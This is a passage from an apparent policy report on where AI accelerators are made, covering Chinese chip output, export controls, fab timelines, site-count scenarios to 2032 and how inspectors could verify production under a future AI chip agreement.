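| 2026 | Bloomberg's sources, 910C only | 600,000 | 470,000 |
| 2026 | Patel and colleagues, Chinese HBM only | 250,000–300,000 | 200,000–240,000 |
| 2026 | Epoch AI, Chinese HBM only | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| 2028 | Epoch AI, Chinese HBM only | – | 1,000,000 |

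For 2027, Epoch AI's projection with Chinese HBM alone falls somewhere between its figures for 2026 and 2028.

Much of the disagreement comes from what each source counts. Bloomberg's sources also gave a total of up to 1.6 million dies for 2026, while Epoch AI's figure of 1.5 million is for accelerators. A 910C needs two dies, so 1.6 million dies would be enough for only 800,000 of them. Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* adds that the 1.6 million includes dies already in stock.

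Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC, in breach of export controls, by ordering through another company. Chinese buyers also acquired about 13 million foreign HBM stacks, many of them in the last weeks before American restrictions took effect at the end of 2024. Because Huawei can draw on these stocks, estimates of what it can ship in a given year are much higher than estimates of what Chinese plants can make. Of the 1.5 million accelerators in Epoch AI's estimate for 2026, only 240,000 use Chinese HBM. Another 430,000 use HBM that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled in earlier years, and 80,000 use HBM smuggled in 2026.

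The remaining 750,000 are 950PRs, a version of the 950 that Huawei designed with memory closer to the kind used in phones. Epoch AI says the 950PR suits the first stage of answering a request, when a model reads the prompt and needs less memory bandwidth. These chips are why an earlier forecast by Patel and colleagues was too low. They expected Huawei to make fewer than a million accelerators in 2026, because its foreign HBM was running out and they thought slower memory unsuitable for leading language models.

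Converting to H100-equivalents adds uncertainty because Epoch AI uses the chips' rated performance. TrendForce relays a report that the 910C reaches 60% of an H100's performance in practice. Using that figure would lower the totals by about a quarter. Smuggling is even harder to measure. Epoch AI infers it from unusual jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors and calls its estimate highly speculative.

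Most of these figures also leave out other Chinese designers. Tom's Hardware reports that Cambricon alone is aiming for 500,000 accelerators in 2026. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei provides about 80% of China's domestic AI computing power, which would put the national total at about 1.1 million H100-equivalents in 2026, compared with about 23 million for Nvidia. China's share of world production is therefore below 5%, even before counting accelerators from Google, Amazon and AMD.

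### HBM or logic as the bottleneck

HBM looks like the tightest constraint on China's more capable accelerators. SMIC would need about 5,500 wafers a month to make every die for Epoch AI's 1.5 million Ascends itself, at the yields calculated above and if 80% of packages work. That is just over a quarter of Nikkei's upper limit of 20,000 for China's output, and much less than SemiAnalysis' estimate.

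Prices and trade talks also suggest that China is short of HBM. Reuters found that Chinese companies pay several times the normal price for it from unofficial sellers. Huawei, Cambricon and two smaller designers raised their accelerator prices by 20–50% as memory costs rose. In the 2025 trade talks, Beijing asked Washington to relax its controls on HBM but did not ask for lithography machines or more access to TSMC, according to Patel and colleagues.

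Liang and Li (2026) put more weight on logic. In *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, they argue that SMIC's limited capacity is a more immediate constraint than Chinese companies' ability to design chips. Their argument is compatible with an HBM shortage. SMIC also has to make Huawei's phone processors, and a small designer may be unable to get wafers even if Huawei has enough. The 950PR doesn't use HBM, so its output depends on logic and ordinary memory.

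HBM supply should constrain Huawei less as CXMT expands. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 as Huawei gets from Chinese makers, and that the gap will narrow to 11 times in 2028. By then, the weakness of each chip will hold Huawei back more. If Huawei compensated by putting more logic in each accelerator, SMIC's capacity could become the main limit.

### Equipment controls and Chinese lithography

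The United States has restricted exports of advanced chipmaking equipment to China since October 2022 and has tightened the rules several times. The rules ban exports of some machines, notably EUV scanners, to any Chinese company. For many other machines, the restrictions depend on who the buyer is and what it says it will make. According to Reuters, the controls were still limiting CXMT's access to the most advanced equipment in October 2026.

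Export rules that depend on who the buyer is have been easy to evade. A company on the entity list can have an unlisted neighbour order the machines. Patel and his co-authors suspected PengXinWei and Pengjin of doing this. Japan and the Netherlands restrict many of the same tools, but in 2024 they had not adopted the American restrictions on particular companies. When the United States announces new controls, Chinese companies often buy years' worth of equipment before other governments follow.

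Export controls also had gaps in September 2025. CXMT was not on the entity list, and ASML could still sell some SMIC plants an older DUV scanner capable of 7 nm work. The controls also cover only some of the equipment for making HBM. Epoch AI finds that Chinese companies can freely buy most of the machines that align and bond stacked dies, but that the machines that fill the vertical connections with metal are restricted.

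Chinese toolmakers are replacing foreign equipment where they can. Naura introduced a machine for bonding dies in March 2026. SiCarrier, which has ties to Huawei, is copying several kinds of foreign tool. Lithography machines are the hardest to replace. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen, including former ASML engineers, had built a prototype EUV machine. The prototype could generate EUV light but had not produced a working chip. The government wanted working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

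A prototype needs much more development before a fab can run it day and night. Chinese engineers know that the approach works and can study existing machines, so they may need less time than the two decades ASML took. Epoch AI expects no Chinese advanced lithography machines in production until after 2030, and thinks this will keep SMIC at the equivalent of 5 nm until at least then.

### Whether controls slow China or help it build a separate supply chain

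Supporters of the controls can point to how little China produces. Patel and colleagues calculated in 2025 that with enough HBM, Huawei could have made more than 5 million 910C chips in 2026, instead of the roughly 300,000 it could make with domestic memory. Epoch AI expects Huawei's output from Chinese HBM to stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM as it got from Chinese makers that year, which Epoch AI considers implausible, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

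Critics reply that the controls have given Chinese suppliers customers they could not have won otherwise. James says SMIC has a captive market because Chinese accelerator designers can no longer have TSMC make their most advanced chips. SMIC can therefore charge higher prices and learn from making more wafers. Chinese AI developers who cannot get Nvidia chips have to use Huawei's Ascend chips, and the faults they find in the software help Huawei fix it. Industry observers quoted by Ma say the move to domestic chips would continue even if Washington relaxed its controls.

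The evidence for the first view is stronger through 2028, because it rests on yields and equipment that China cannot improve quickly. The second view may matter more in the 2030s, but it is hard to test because the Chinese government was spending heavily on a domestic chip industry well before 2022. CXMT's history also counts against a simple version of the second view, because the company grew quickly while it could still buy foreign machines. Access to equipment may have helped it more than the loss of foreign competitors did.

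The controls also reduce the information available to inspectors. Rhodium Group reports that Japanese and Dutch toolmakers opposed a ban on servicing equipment in China partly because their engineers would no longer see how Chinese fabs use it. The toolmakers' service records could help inspectors check a declaration. As Chinese fabs replace foreign machines with domestic ones, fewer such records will exist outside China.

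### What China would have to declare

A list based on confirmed or imminent production would contain at least seven Chinese sites: SMIC's and CXMT's in three cities each, and XMC's in Wuhan. If the claim of 11 Huawei fabs is right, and inspectors also visited Hua Hong and at least one plant of each main packaging contractor, the list would contain more than 20. Outsiders could not tell which number was closer to the truth without entering the plants.

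The duty to declare would be hard to assign. Huawei denies that it controls the fabs linked to it, and the companies whose names are on them may not make the decisions. The Chinese government could instead submit the list of sites, as states do under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and guarantee that it is complete. The company running each fab would then supply the production figures. Some SMIC buildings are physically joined but legally separate, so the agreement should define a site by its physical layout.

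Outside China, ASML's sales records show which fabs have the EUV machines needed for the newest nodes. In China, the records can't identify the fabs making advanced chips, because SMIC makes its best chips with DUV machines that other fabs use for ordinary 28 nm work. An agreement would have to cover every Chinese fab with suitable DUV machines, or find another way to confirm that the older fabs had not switched to 7 nm. Counting HBM stacks would not be enough, because half of the Ascend chips that Epoch AI expects in 2026 contain no HBM.

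China makes less than 5% of the world's new AI computing power, so inspectors could in principle cover 95% of it without visiting any Chinese plant. But China's share may grow. Epoch AI calculates that if China's memory industry grew much faster than most analysts expect, Huawei could produce 12–18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, or 12–18% of Nvidia's projected output for 2028. Even a small share is already a large number of chips, since Huawei's expected output for 2026 equals about 880,000 H100s, while the largest training clusters in the world had around 100,000 accelerators in late 2024.

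## How fast the number of sites and declarants could grow

About 30 sites worldwide now help make AI accelerators, counting logic, memory and packaging. By 2032 there could be between about 40 and 80. More sites would not necessarily make inspectors' work much harder, because most new plants start small and many belong to companies that already operate one of the current sites. A forecast therefore needs to cover each site's share of production as well as the number of sites.

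### Measuring concentration

To find the coverage count, rank the sites by output and add up their shares, largest first, until the total reaches 95%. Another measure, the effective number of sites, uses every site's share:

effective number of sites = 1 ÷ (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

Each s is one site's share of output, as a fraction. Ten equal sites give an effective number of 10. If one of the ten makes nearly everything, the effective number is close to 1. Two invented industries show how the measures behave.

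| | Industry A | Industry B |
|---|---|---|
| Shares of output | 40, 25, 15, 10, 5 and 5% | 25, 20, 15, 10 and 10%, plus four sites with 5% each |
| Number of sites | 6 | 9 |
| Sum of squared shares | 0.26 | 0.155 |
| Effective number of sites | 3.8 | 6.5 |
| 95% coverage count | 5 | 8 |

The effective number depends mainly on the large sites. Suppose five 1% sites replace one of the 5% sites in Industry A. The effective number hardly changes, and the 95% coverage count is still five, but inspectors who wanted to cover 99% of output would have to visit nine sites instead of six. The coverage count is the better guide to workload if the target is high enough. Both measures need an output figure for every site, so neither helps with a plant that inspectors don't know about.

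### How long a new fab takes

VerWey (2021), in *No Permits, No Fabs*, found that about 635 fabs built on new sites between 1990 and 2020 took an average of 682 days, a little under two years, to go from the start of construction to the start of production. More recent figures from Exyte, an engineering company that has worked on close to 300 fabs, also include time for design and permitting, as reported in Semiconductor Digest.

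| Region | Construction start to production, 1990–2020 | The same, 2010–2020 | Exyte: permitting to first wafers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 584 days | – | – |
| South Korea | 620 days | – | – |
| Taiwan | 654 days | 642 days | About 20 months |
| Europe and Middle East | 690 days | – | 34 months |
| China | 701 days | 675 days | – |
| Americas | 736 days | 918 days (US only) | 38 months |
| Southeast Asia | 781 days | – | – |

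The two sets of figures for the United States are consistent. The 918 days are about 30 months, and permitting and design could account for the other eight months. American fabs also take longer to build than they did in the 1990s, when the average was 665 days. Exyte's figure for Taiwan is less certain because it describes one large fab. Exyte's *Challenges and opportunities in semiconductor fab planning and construction* gives a Taiwanese average of 19 months, but that covers only the time until the builder hands over the plant, which may be well before the first wafers. Taiwan clearly builds fabs faster than the United States, though perhaps not twice as fast.

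These averages understate the time that matters for a declaration, because VerWey's sample includes fabs for simple chips and because a plant can start production long before it makes many chips. For leading-edge plants, C.C. Wei's figure of three to five years is more realistic.

For a new campus to make accelerators in volume by the end of 2028, it must already be under construction. For 2030, construction would have to start by about 2027. The list of sites for 2028 is therefore fairly predictable, but the list for 2032 could include plants that nobody has announced.

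New buildings on existing campuses can appear sooner, and VerWey's figures exclude them. TSMC built or converted nine fab phases a year in 2025 and 2026, up from an average of four, according to Tom's Hardware. But it plans to add, by the end of 2028, only two campuses that can make accelerators.

### How often plans slip

No public source measures how often chipmakers delay or cancel announced fabs, but *Fab Tracker February 2026* (2026), an industry list of plant projects, and later news reports include some examples.

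| Project | Earlier plan | Latest plan | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel, Ohio | 2025 | 2030–31 | Under construction |
| Intel, Magdeburg and Poland | Announced | None | Cancelled |
| Samsung, Taylor | 2026 | 2027 | Installing equipment |
| TSMC, second Kumamoto fab | 2027, on 6 nm | 2028, on N3 | Under construction |
| Rapidus, AI chips | 2027 | Year to March 2029, or later | Pilot line running |
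| Micron, new cleanroom in Taoyuan | 2028 | No date | Construction paused |
| Solidigm, New York | Proposed | None | Dropped |

These cases don't show how often projects fail, because delays and cancellations attract more attention than plants that open on time. TSMC, however, now expects its second Arizona fab to start slightly earlier than planned, and SK Hynix brought forward its schedule for a new memory fab in Cheongju.

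Intel and Samsung stopped work mainly because they lacked customers. Micron has plenty of customers but is in a pay dispute with its Taoyuan union. It halted work there in mid-October (Han, 2026, *Micron has paused a Taiwan cleanroom since October amid labor dispute*). The plant was due to make ordinary memory and HBM (UA.News, *Micron nearly halts construction of Taiwan plant over labor dispute*).

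SK Hynix's subsidiary Solidigm dropped plans for a $45 billion flash-memory plant in New York in December. The Korea Times' *SK hynix drops $45 billion NAND factory plan in upstate New York* (2026) cites a slowing flash market and American export controls. Solidigm had planned to pay for the plant with sales from its factory in Dalian, China, but the US government had not licensed more equipment for Dalian. Export controls meant to slow China thus helped stop a fab in the United States, though this plant would not have been declared because flash memory is not part of an accelerator.

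Projects whose owners already have customers and a nearly finished building seem to be delayed by about a year. Projects without customers are delayed much longer or abandoned.

A site can also join the list without new construction. Micron is buying a fab in Tongluo, Taiwan, from the chipmaker Powerchip and expects to increase production there in 2027 after converting it.

Any register of sites would need frequent revision. The *300mm Fab Outlook Report* (2026) from SEMI, the chip-equipment industry's trade association, tracks 424 fabs and production lines that use twelve-inch wafers, the size used in leading-edge fabs. Between June and the third-quarter edition, SEMI updated its entries for 163 of them, added 14 and recorded one closure. Many of the updates probably concern dates or capacity, which a declaration would also have to include. SEMI's *World Fab Forecast* (2026) covers all wafer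 sizes and lists 1,612 facilities, including 150 future ones that may not reach volume production.

The count also depends on how a project is defined. 张 put the number of TSMC projects at nearly 25 after the October call, while Observer put it at nearly 20. Both gave the same breakdown by region.

### Published forecasts and how they fared

TrendForce's May 2023 forecast of chipmaking capacity by country, reported by Taipei Times (2023), is the oldest such forecast to reach its target date. TrendForce revised its outlook in December 2023, according to Semiconductor Digest, and again in *Foundry Capacity Market Share of Advanced Process to Decline in Taiwan, Korea* (2024). Later versions appear in DRAMeXchange's *U.S. to Hold Over 20% of Advanced Semiconductor Capacity by 2030* (2025) and SemiMedia's *Global chip capacity shifts as U.S. advanced node share seen reaching 28%* (2025). The Semiconductor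 Industry Association (SIA), the American chip industry's trade association, and the Boston Consulting Group (BCG) published their own forecast in *Emerging Resilience in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2024).

| Forecast | Chips covered | Year forecast | Taiwan | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrendForce, May 2023 | 7 nm and newer | 2026 | 66% | 12% | 1% |
| TrendForce, December 2023 | 16/14 nm and newer | 2027 | 60% | – | – |
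| TrendForce, May 2024 | 16/14 nm and newer | 2027 | 55% | 22% | – |
| SIA and BCG, May 2024 | Below 10 nm | 2032 | 47% | 28% | 2% |
| TrendForce, March 2025 | "Advanced" | 2030 | 58% | 22% | – |
| TrendForce, December 2025 | "Advanced" | 2030 | 55% | 28% | – |

TrendForce's forecast for 2026 seems to have been too high for the United States and too low for China. SEMI put world capacity at 7 nm and below at 850,000 wafers a month in 2024 and expected it to grow about 14% a year, which implies roughly 1.1 million in 2026. TSMC's first Arizona fab probably has a capacity of about 25,000 wafers a month, or 2% of that total. Intel's new Arizona fab might add 40,000 when full, but TrendForce appears to have left out Intel's own production, since it called the American share in 2023 very small. Samsung's fab in Taylor, which could have raised the American share, has not opened. Estimates of SMIC's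 advanced capacity range from under 20,000 to 60,000 wafers a month, or about 2–5% of the world total.

TrendForce also revised its timing. In May 2024 it expected the United States to reach 22% in 2027, but ten months later it expected that share in 2030. By December 2025 it had raised the 2030 figure to 28%. Forecasters have been right that production is moving to the United States but have expected it too soon.

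These forecasts are weak evidence of how many sites there will be to inspect. They cover all chips at the listed nodes, including phone processors, and TSMC could raise the American share to 28% by expanding in Phoenix alone. The shift in SIA's forecast is also narrow, since SIA expects the US share of the world's total fab capacity to rise only from 10% to 14% by 2032.

### Three scenarios to 2032

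No organisation publishes a forecast of AI chip sites, so the figures in this part are original estimates. They start from the plants and dates described in the sections on each maker and extend them under three sets of assumptions:

- **Slow dispersal.** New TSMC campuses open a year or two late. Samsung makes few accelerators, Intel starts after 2030, and Rapidus and Terafab never make them in volume. In China, only SMIC's three sites make accelerator logic.
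- **Central case.** TSMC keeps to its dates. Samsung makes some accelerators at Taylor from 2028, Intel and Rapidus follow by 2030, and Terafab by 2032. One Huawei-linked fab makes accelerators by 2028 and two do so by 2032.
- **Fast dispersal.** Samsung and Intel win large orders. Terafab meets Elon Musk's October target of volume production in the second half of 2028, although Observer notes that he called the date very uncertain. TSMC builds a campus in Texas. Eight Huawei-linked fabs make accelerators by 2032, and packagers open plants in more countries.

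The coverage count requires an assumption about each logic site's share of the world's new AI computing power. TSMC does not publish output by campus, so even the shares for 2026 are guesses. The central case uses the following:

| Logic site | 2026 | 2028 | 2030 | 2032 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC, Tainan | 80% | 45% | 28% | 20% |
| TSMC, Phoenix | 13% | 13% | 17% | 20% |
| TSMC, Kaohsiung | 2% | 20% | 20% | 17% |
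| TSMC, Hsinchu | 2% | 12% | 11% | 9% |
| TSMC, Taichung | – | 1% | 9% | 15% |
| TSMC, Kumamoto | – | 2% | 3% | 3% |
| Samsung, Taylor | – | 2% | 4% | 4% |
| Intel, Arizona | – | – | 2% | 3% |
| Terafab | – | – | – | 2% |
| Rapidus, Chitose | – | – | 1% | 1% |
| SMIC, three sites together | 3% | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| Huawei-linked fabs | – | 1% | 1% | 2% |
| **Effective number of sites** | **1.5** | **3.6** | **5.8** | **6.9** |

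In this forecast, the United States has 23% of production in 2030 and 29% in 2032. Its share rises later than in TrendForce's latest forecast and at about the same time as in SIA's. Taiwan keeps 68% in 2030, more than TrendForce expects, because TSMC starts its newest nodes there and many accelerators will use them.

The scenario table adds HBM and packaging sites, including those in China. It counts each company once, even if it works at several stages. It counts fabs and packaging plants in the same city separately, which may overstate the number of sites by two or three. It leaves out plants that make only interposers or very small volumes of accelerators.

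| Year | Dispersal | Sites | Logic sites among them | Declarants | Host states | 95% coverage count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | Current | 31 | 7 | 13 | 5 | 3 |
| 2028 | Slow | 35 | 7 | 13 | 6 | 4 |
| 2028 | Central | 41 | 11 | 14 | 7 | 7 |
| 2028 | Fast | 54 | 16 | 19 | 7 | 11 |
| 2030 | Slow | 40 | 10 | 13 | 7 | 6 |
| 2030 | Central | 49 | 13 | 16 | 7 | 9 |
| 2030 | Fast | 66 | 19 | 24 | 8 | 14 |
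| 2032 | Slow | 43 | 11 | 13 | 7 | 7 |
| 2032 | Central | 55 | 15 | 18 | 8 | 10 |
| 2032 | Fast | 78 | 24 | 28 | 10 | 19 |

In the central case, the list grows by about four sites a year but by less than one declarant a year. The number of sites needed for 95% coverage more than triples, to ten in 2032, mainly because TSMC spreads accelerator production from Tainan to its other campuses. Six of those ten sites belong to TSMC. The small counts are sensitive to the assumed shares. For example, if Phoenix made 15% of the total today instead of 13%, two sites would cover 95%.

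The fast case adds about eight sites and two or three declarants a year. Most of the new declarants are Chinese. The total of 28 declarants in 2032 assumes that each of the eight Huawei-linked fabs reports as a separate company. If one company reported for all eight, the total would be 21.

China's share of production matters more than its number of plants. In the central case, in 2030 inspectors could still cover 95% of production without entering China, but only by visiting every logic site elsewhere. By 2032 they could not, because China's share would be 6%. In the fast case, its share would pass 5% by 2028.

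New host states will probably be countries that gain packaging or memory plants. Singapore and Malaysia are next, because Micron and Intel are finishing plants there. SIA expects countries in Southeast Asia, Latin America and Eastern Europe to do more chip assembly, testing and packaging. Much of that work will involve ordinary chips, so those countries might not all need to join an agreement.

### How many sites inspectors could handle

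None of the main proposals estimates how many inspectors a chip agreement would need. A rough calculation can start from the 1987 missile treaty, which allowed the United States to keep up to 30 inspectors at Votkinsk. Keeping one post staffed day and night takes about five people, so a team of 30 could fill four posts and leave ten people to study records and visit production lines. Suppose each logic site has a team of 30, and each HBM or packaging site takes up the time of ten inspectors.

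| | Sites | Inspectors | Possible routes between plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 31 | 450 | 234 |
| 2032, slow | 43 | 650 | 442 |
| 2032, central | 55 | 850 | 714 |
| 2032, fast | 78 | 1,260 | 1,421 |

Recruiting inspectors would be harder than paying for them. If each inspector cost $300,000 a year, the central case would cost about $255 million in 2032, less than half of one percent of TSMC's capital budget for 2026. But inspectors need experience in leading-edge fabs to tell a real yield problem from an invented one, and the chipmakers are competing to hire the same people.

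The last column shows the number of routes by which dies or HBM stacks could reach a packaging plant. Most will never carry anything, since Chinese plants, for example, mainly supply one another. But the number of routes grows much faster than the number of sites, and inspectors have to reconcile the records at both ends of each route in use.

Permanent monitoring would probably become impractical at around 150 sites. With the central case's mix of plants, monitoring that many would take about 2,300 inspectors, nearly as many people as the IAEA employs for all its work. An agency could handle more sites by visiting most of them only occasionally, as the IAEA does with its 700 or more facilities. But occasional visits would reveal less about chip production than about nuclear material. Nuclear inspectors can measure uranium and plutonium and check that the amounts balance, while chip inspectors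 have no equally simple check on yield, which differs between designs and changes from month to month.

Even the fast case stays well below 150 sites in 2032. The list of sites could pass 150 much sooner if the agreement covered every fab that might make a usable AI chip. Putting a full team at each of the 424 fabs and lines on SEMI's list would take more than 12,000 inspectors. The definition of a relevant plant could therefore affect the inspection workload more than the construction of new plants.

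### Thirty declared sites and one undeclared site

Suppose 30 declared sites make 98% of the world's new AI computing power and one undeclared site makes the other 2%. Nvidia's output alone is about 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026, so the undeclared site would make at least 460,000 that year, enough for several training clusters as large as the biggest of late 2024.

Finding the chips afterwards would be difficult. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Raymond Koopmanschap and Otto Barten conclude that satellites can reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. The undeclared site could fill 46 data centres of that size a year, or a larger number of smaller ones. They estimate that the world had 20.2 million frontier AI chips, of which perhaps a million would remain unaccounted for after a thorough search of ownership records. The site's annual output would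 add substantially to that million.

Adding 20 declared sites would require a few hundred more inspectors. Those inspectors would do little to find an undeclared site unless it bought memory or packaging from a declared company. To hide as much output as an undeclared site could, the declared plants would have to conceal about 2% of their combined output, and inspectors could return to recount it.

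Inspectors could also meet a 95% coverage target without noticing the undeclared site. A 99% target would be safer, but they would have to cover six of the seven logic sites today and 14 of the 15 in the central case for 2032, including small producers.

At present, though, a false declaration at the largest plant could hide more than the undeclared site makes. In the earlier example, reporting a 65% yield instead of 70% concealed about 7% of a fab's output. At a plant with 80% of world production, that would be nearly 6% of the total. In the central case, the largest site's share is 20% by 2032, and the same false figure would hide only about 1.4% of the total. An agency starting now should therefore concentrate first on accurate counts at TSMC. As production spreads, it should put more effort into checking that the list of sites is complete.

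### Why a secret frontier fab is unlikely for now

A plant that made 2% of the world's AI computing power would be hard to build in secret. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that for the coming years frontier fabs will remain too large and complex to hide.

Their paper does not estimate the smallest fab that could make such chips, but construction data support the claim. According to Semiconductor Digest, a large modern fab can have 40,000 square metres of cleanroom and 2,000 process tools, and takes 30–40 million hours of labour to build. VerWey adds that a fab may use five million gallons of water a day and as much electricity as 50,000 homes. One EUV machine ships in 40 freight containers, and ASML knows where it sends each machine. A smaller fab would need less of everything, but still nearly every type of specialised machine.

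The argument weakens as developers need less computing power to build a dangerous AI system. Koopmanschap and Barten expect better algorithms to reduce the computing power needed. They also expect faster chips, and training methods that link distant machines, to make limits harder to enforce. A state or company that needs less computing power could use fewer or less advanced chips, which a smaller and simpler fab could make.

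They think other parts of a chip agreement would hold up better. Inspectors can follow each new chip from the fab to a declared data centre whether the limit is 100,000 chips or 100. They expect the search for hidden data centres to fail before controls on fabs do, because a secret fab would still be larger and easier to find than a data centre that broke the limit. They suggest tracking chipmaking equipment as well as chips, to make secret fabs harder to equip.

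Their case is convincing for new frontier fabs, but it does not cover existing plants that make less advanced chips. At the yields estimated for SMIC, about 2,900 wafers a month would provide enough dies for Huawei accelerators equivalent to 460,000 H100s, if enough memory and packaging were available. That is a small part of a typical large fab's capacity. Such a plant could be missing from the list, even if it were well known, if its government refused to declare it or the agreement defined AI chips too narrowly. Inspectors could not determine from satellite images what it was making, so they would need permission to enter. Koopmanschap and Barten deliberately leave such questions of sovereignty out of their analysis.

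They also expect the supply chain to remain concentrated for some years. That seems right for logic chips through 2028, but it is already less true of packaging. The 2030s are harder to judge, because Chinese toolmakers may by then be able to supply complete lines for advanced chips. Tracking equipment would then depend on China opening its toolmakers' records.

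## Whether an early agreement could lock concentration in

In the central forecast, the number of sites that help make AI accelerators rises from 31 today to 55 in 2032. An early agreement could try to stop that rise by limiting where companies build, or it could let them build and require a declaration for every new plant. Both options are reasons to act soon, but they would require very different things of governments.

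States would have to give something up to keep production concentrated. Japan, for example, would have to do without AI chips from Chitose, and China would have to keep its industry small. Keeping production declared only requires states to report what they build and let inspectors in. Nuclear safeguards rely on declaration and let states build as many power stations as they like. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) explains that all but ten states have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, and that they must declare how much nuclear material they have and where it is.

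A freeze on new sites would also save little money on inspections. A ban on new campuses that allowed unfinished ones to be completed would still leave about 41 sites in the central case, compared with 55 without a ban. On the staffing assumptions used earlier, 41 sites need about 630 inspectors and 55 need 850. The ban would save about $66 million a year, a tiny fraction of the price of one leading-edge fab. A better reason to limit new plants is that a state could use them if it left the agreement.

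| Measure | Would it keep production concentrated? | Who has to agree |
|---|---|---|
| Notice before construction | No | Host states |
| Register of key machines | No | States that export the machines, and host states for inspections |
| Commitment to chip identifiers | No | The foundry |
| Limits on equipment transfers | Yes, except where a country makes its own machines | Exporting and importing states |
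| Cap on output | Partly | Every producing state |
| Consolidation into a few sites | Yes | Every producing state |

### Notice and a register of machines

A notice rule would require companies to report a plant before it can produce anything. They could do so when they apply for a building permit, order lithography machines or finish a cleanroom. The host state would have to write this requirement into its own law, but it usually knows about the plant already because it grants the permits and often pays part of the cost.

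The IAEA's history shows why the timing matters. Under its original rule, a state did not have to hand over a new plant's design until 180 days before nuclear material arrived. In 1992 the agency began asking for this information as soon as a state decided to build. Iran accepted the newer rule in 2003, returned to the older one in 2007, and in 2009 disclosed an unfinished enrichment plant near Qom. The agency held that Iran had no right to switch back on its own, but it could not make Iran comply.

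A rule requiring notice of new construction would also miss conversions of existing plants. TSMC turned an LCD factory into a packaging plant, and SMIC could make 7 nm chips with machines from a 28 nm line. The rule would therefore have to cover changes in what a plant makes.

A register of machines would require ASML to report the serial number, buyer and location of each EUV machine, and the owner to report any later move or sale. Unlike a count of chips, the register could easily include machines that ASML sold before the agreement. If ASML's plans hold, the register would grow by about 260 machines between 2026 and 2028, few enough for inspectors to check each one. The Dutch government could act on its own to require ASML's reports, but inspectors would need the host states' permission to see the machines.

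The EUV register would miss SMIC, which uses DUV machines. To cover SMIC, states would have to add DUV scanners and the machines that stack HBM. The register would then be much longer, and Japan, the United States and eventually China would have to supply records too.

### Fixing TSMC's record of chip identifiers

Cankaya's *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips* proposes a precaution that TSMC could take without waiting for any government. Modern processors carry an identifier that the fab burns into one-time fuses while testing the wafer. It typically gives the production lot, the wafer and the die's position on the wafer. An inspector can read it through test pins on the circuit board without opening the package. A smuggler could garble the identifier by blowing more fuses, but forging a different one would require opening the package and reworking the metal with an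 ion beam.

TSMC would put each identifier on its list through a hash function, which turns data into a short code that changes if the data changes. It would then combine the codes in pairs, hash each pair, and repeat until one code remained. TSMC would publish only that last code, which reveals neither the identifiers nor how many there are.

If inspectors later found an accelerator, TSMC could prove that the chip's identifier was on the list by giving them the codes along one branch of the tree, about 20 for a list of a million chips. If someone had changed the list in the meantime, the recalculated code would no longer match the published one. Cankaya wants this protection partly because Taiwanese authorities detained three people in 2025 over the alleged theft of TSMC's process secrets. An insider who can take secrets might also erase records for smugglers.

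The commitment would cost almost nothing, and it could cover chips from past years if TSMC still has the records. Cankaya argues that TSMC should publish the code soon, because people will trust a record more if TSMC committed to it before anyone had a reason to dispute it.

Cankaya infers that TSMC keeps a complete archive, which is a reasonable guess because foundries use such identifiers to trace defects. The code would show that nobody had changed the list, but not that the list was complete. Cankaya replies that someone who left chips out of an old list would have needed to plan secret production before governments cared about it. This is persuasive for past chips but not for future ones, because a company that expects an agreement has a reason to omit some dies. Inspectors would therefore have to check new entries at the fab.

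If TSMC included each die's test result in the commitment, it could not later relabel working dies as failures. The record still would not show where a chip went after it left the fab, and Cankaya treats tracking that as a separate task. Samsung, Intel and SMIC would each have to publish codes for their own records.

### Why the draft treaty is stricter on equipment than on chips

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues requires the Executive Council's consensus for sales of chipmaking equipment but not for sales of accelerators, mainly because equipment keeps producing chips after a state withdraws.

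A state that leaves the agreement can end up with far more accelerators if it has imported chipmaking equipment than if it has imported the accelerators themselves. If it imported a million accelerators, it keeps them, but they soon fall behind newer ones. If it imported the equipment for a fab with 20,000 wafer starts a month, the fab could supply dies for 420,000 accelerators a month, or more than a million in under three months, assuming 42 good dies per wafer and two dies per accelerator, as in the earlier illustration. The state would also need memory and packaging, and its output would probably decline if foreign companies stopped servicing the machines.

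Withdrawal is a realistic worry. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, reports that Plan A, a proposal for a US–China agreement, gives such a deal roughly a 48% chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. If that is anywhere near right, negotiators have to consider which fabs each state would have if the deal failed.

Parties could not sell chips or equipment to states outside the treaty. This ban is also meant to give those states a reason to join, according to notes to an annotated version of the draft on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, since members would have access to both. Users in those states could still rent computing power from monitored data centres in member states, though the notes suggest that parties could ban this too.

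The United States and China would each have a veto on the Council. On a literal reading, China could stop ASML from selling machines for TSMC's Arizona fabs. The United States probably wouldn't accept that without an exemption for plants already planned, and the exemption would allow much of the dispersal expected by 2030.

The rule would also affect countries unevenly. Rapidus or a new fab in the Gulf would need imported machines, so the Council could stop either by blocking the imports. China is learning to make its own machines, and a rule on sales between countries would not cover a Chinese toolmaker supplying a Chinese fab. To close that gap, China would have to accept limits on its domestic industry as well.

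### Caps and consolidation

The draft treaty would also let the Council cap the world's annual output of AI chips. Negotiators would first have to choose what to count. Under a cap on wafer starts, output could still rise with yield, as it probably will at CXMT. If the cap applied to the number of accelerators, designers could make each one more powerful. The cap would therefore have to apply to total computing power, and the parties would have to agree on a rating for every design.

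A cap on output would leave the fabs in place, so a state that withdrew from the agreement could return them to full production. Owners would want compensation for the idle capacity or permission to close some plants. Closures would make production more concentrated, but the governments that had subsidised the newest plants would probably fight to keep them open.

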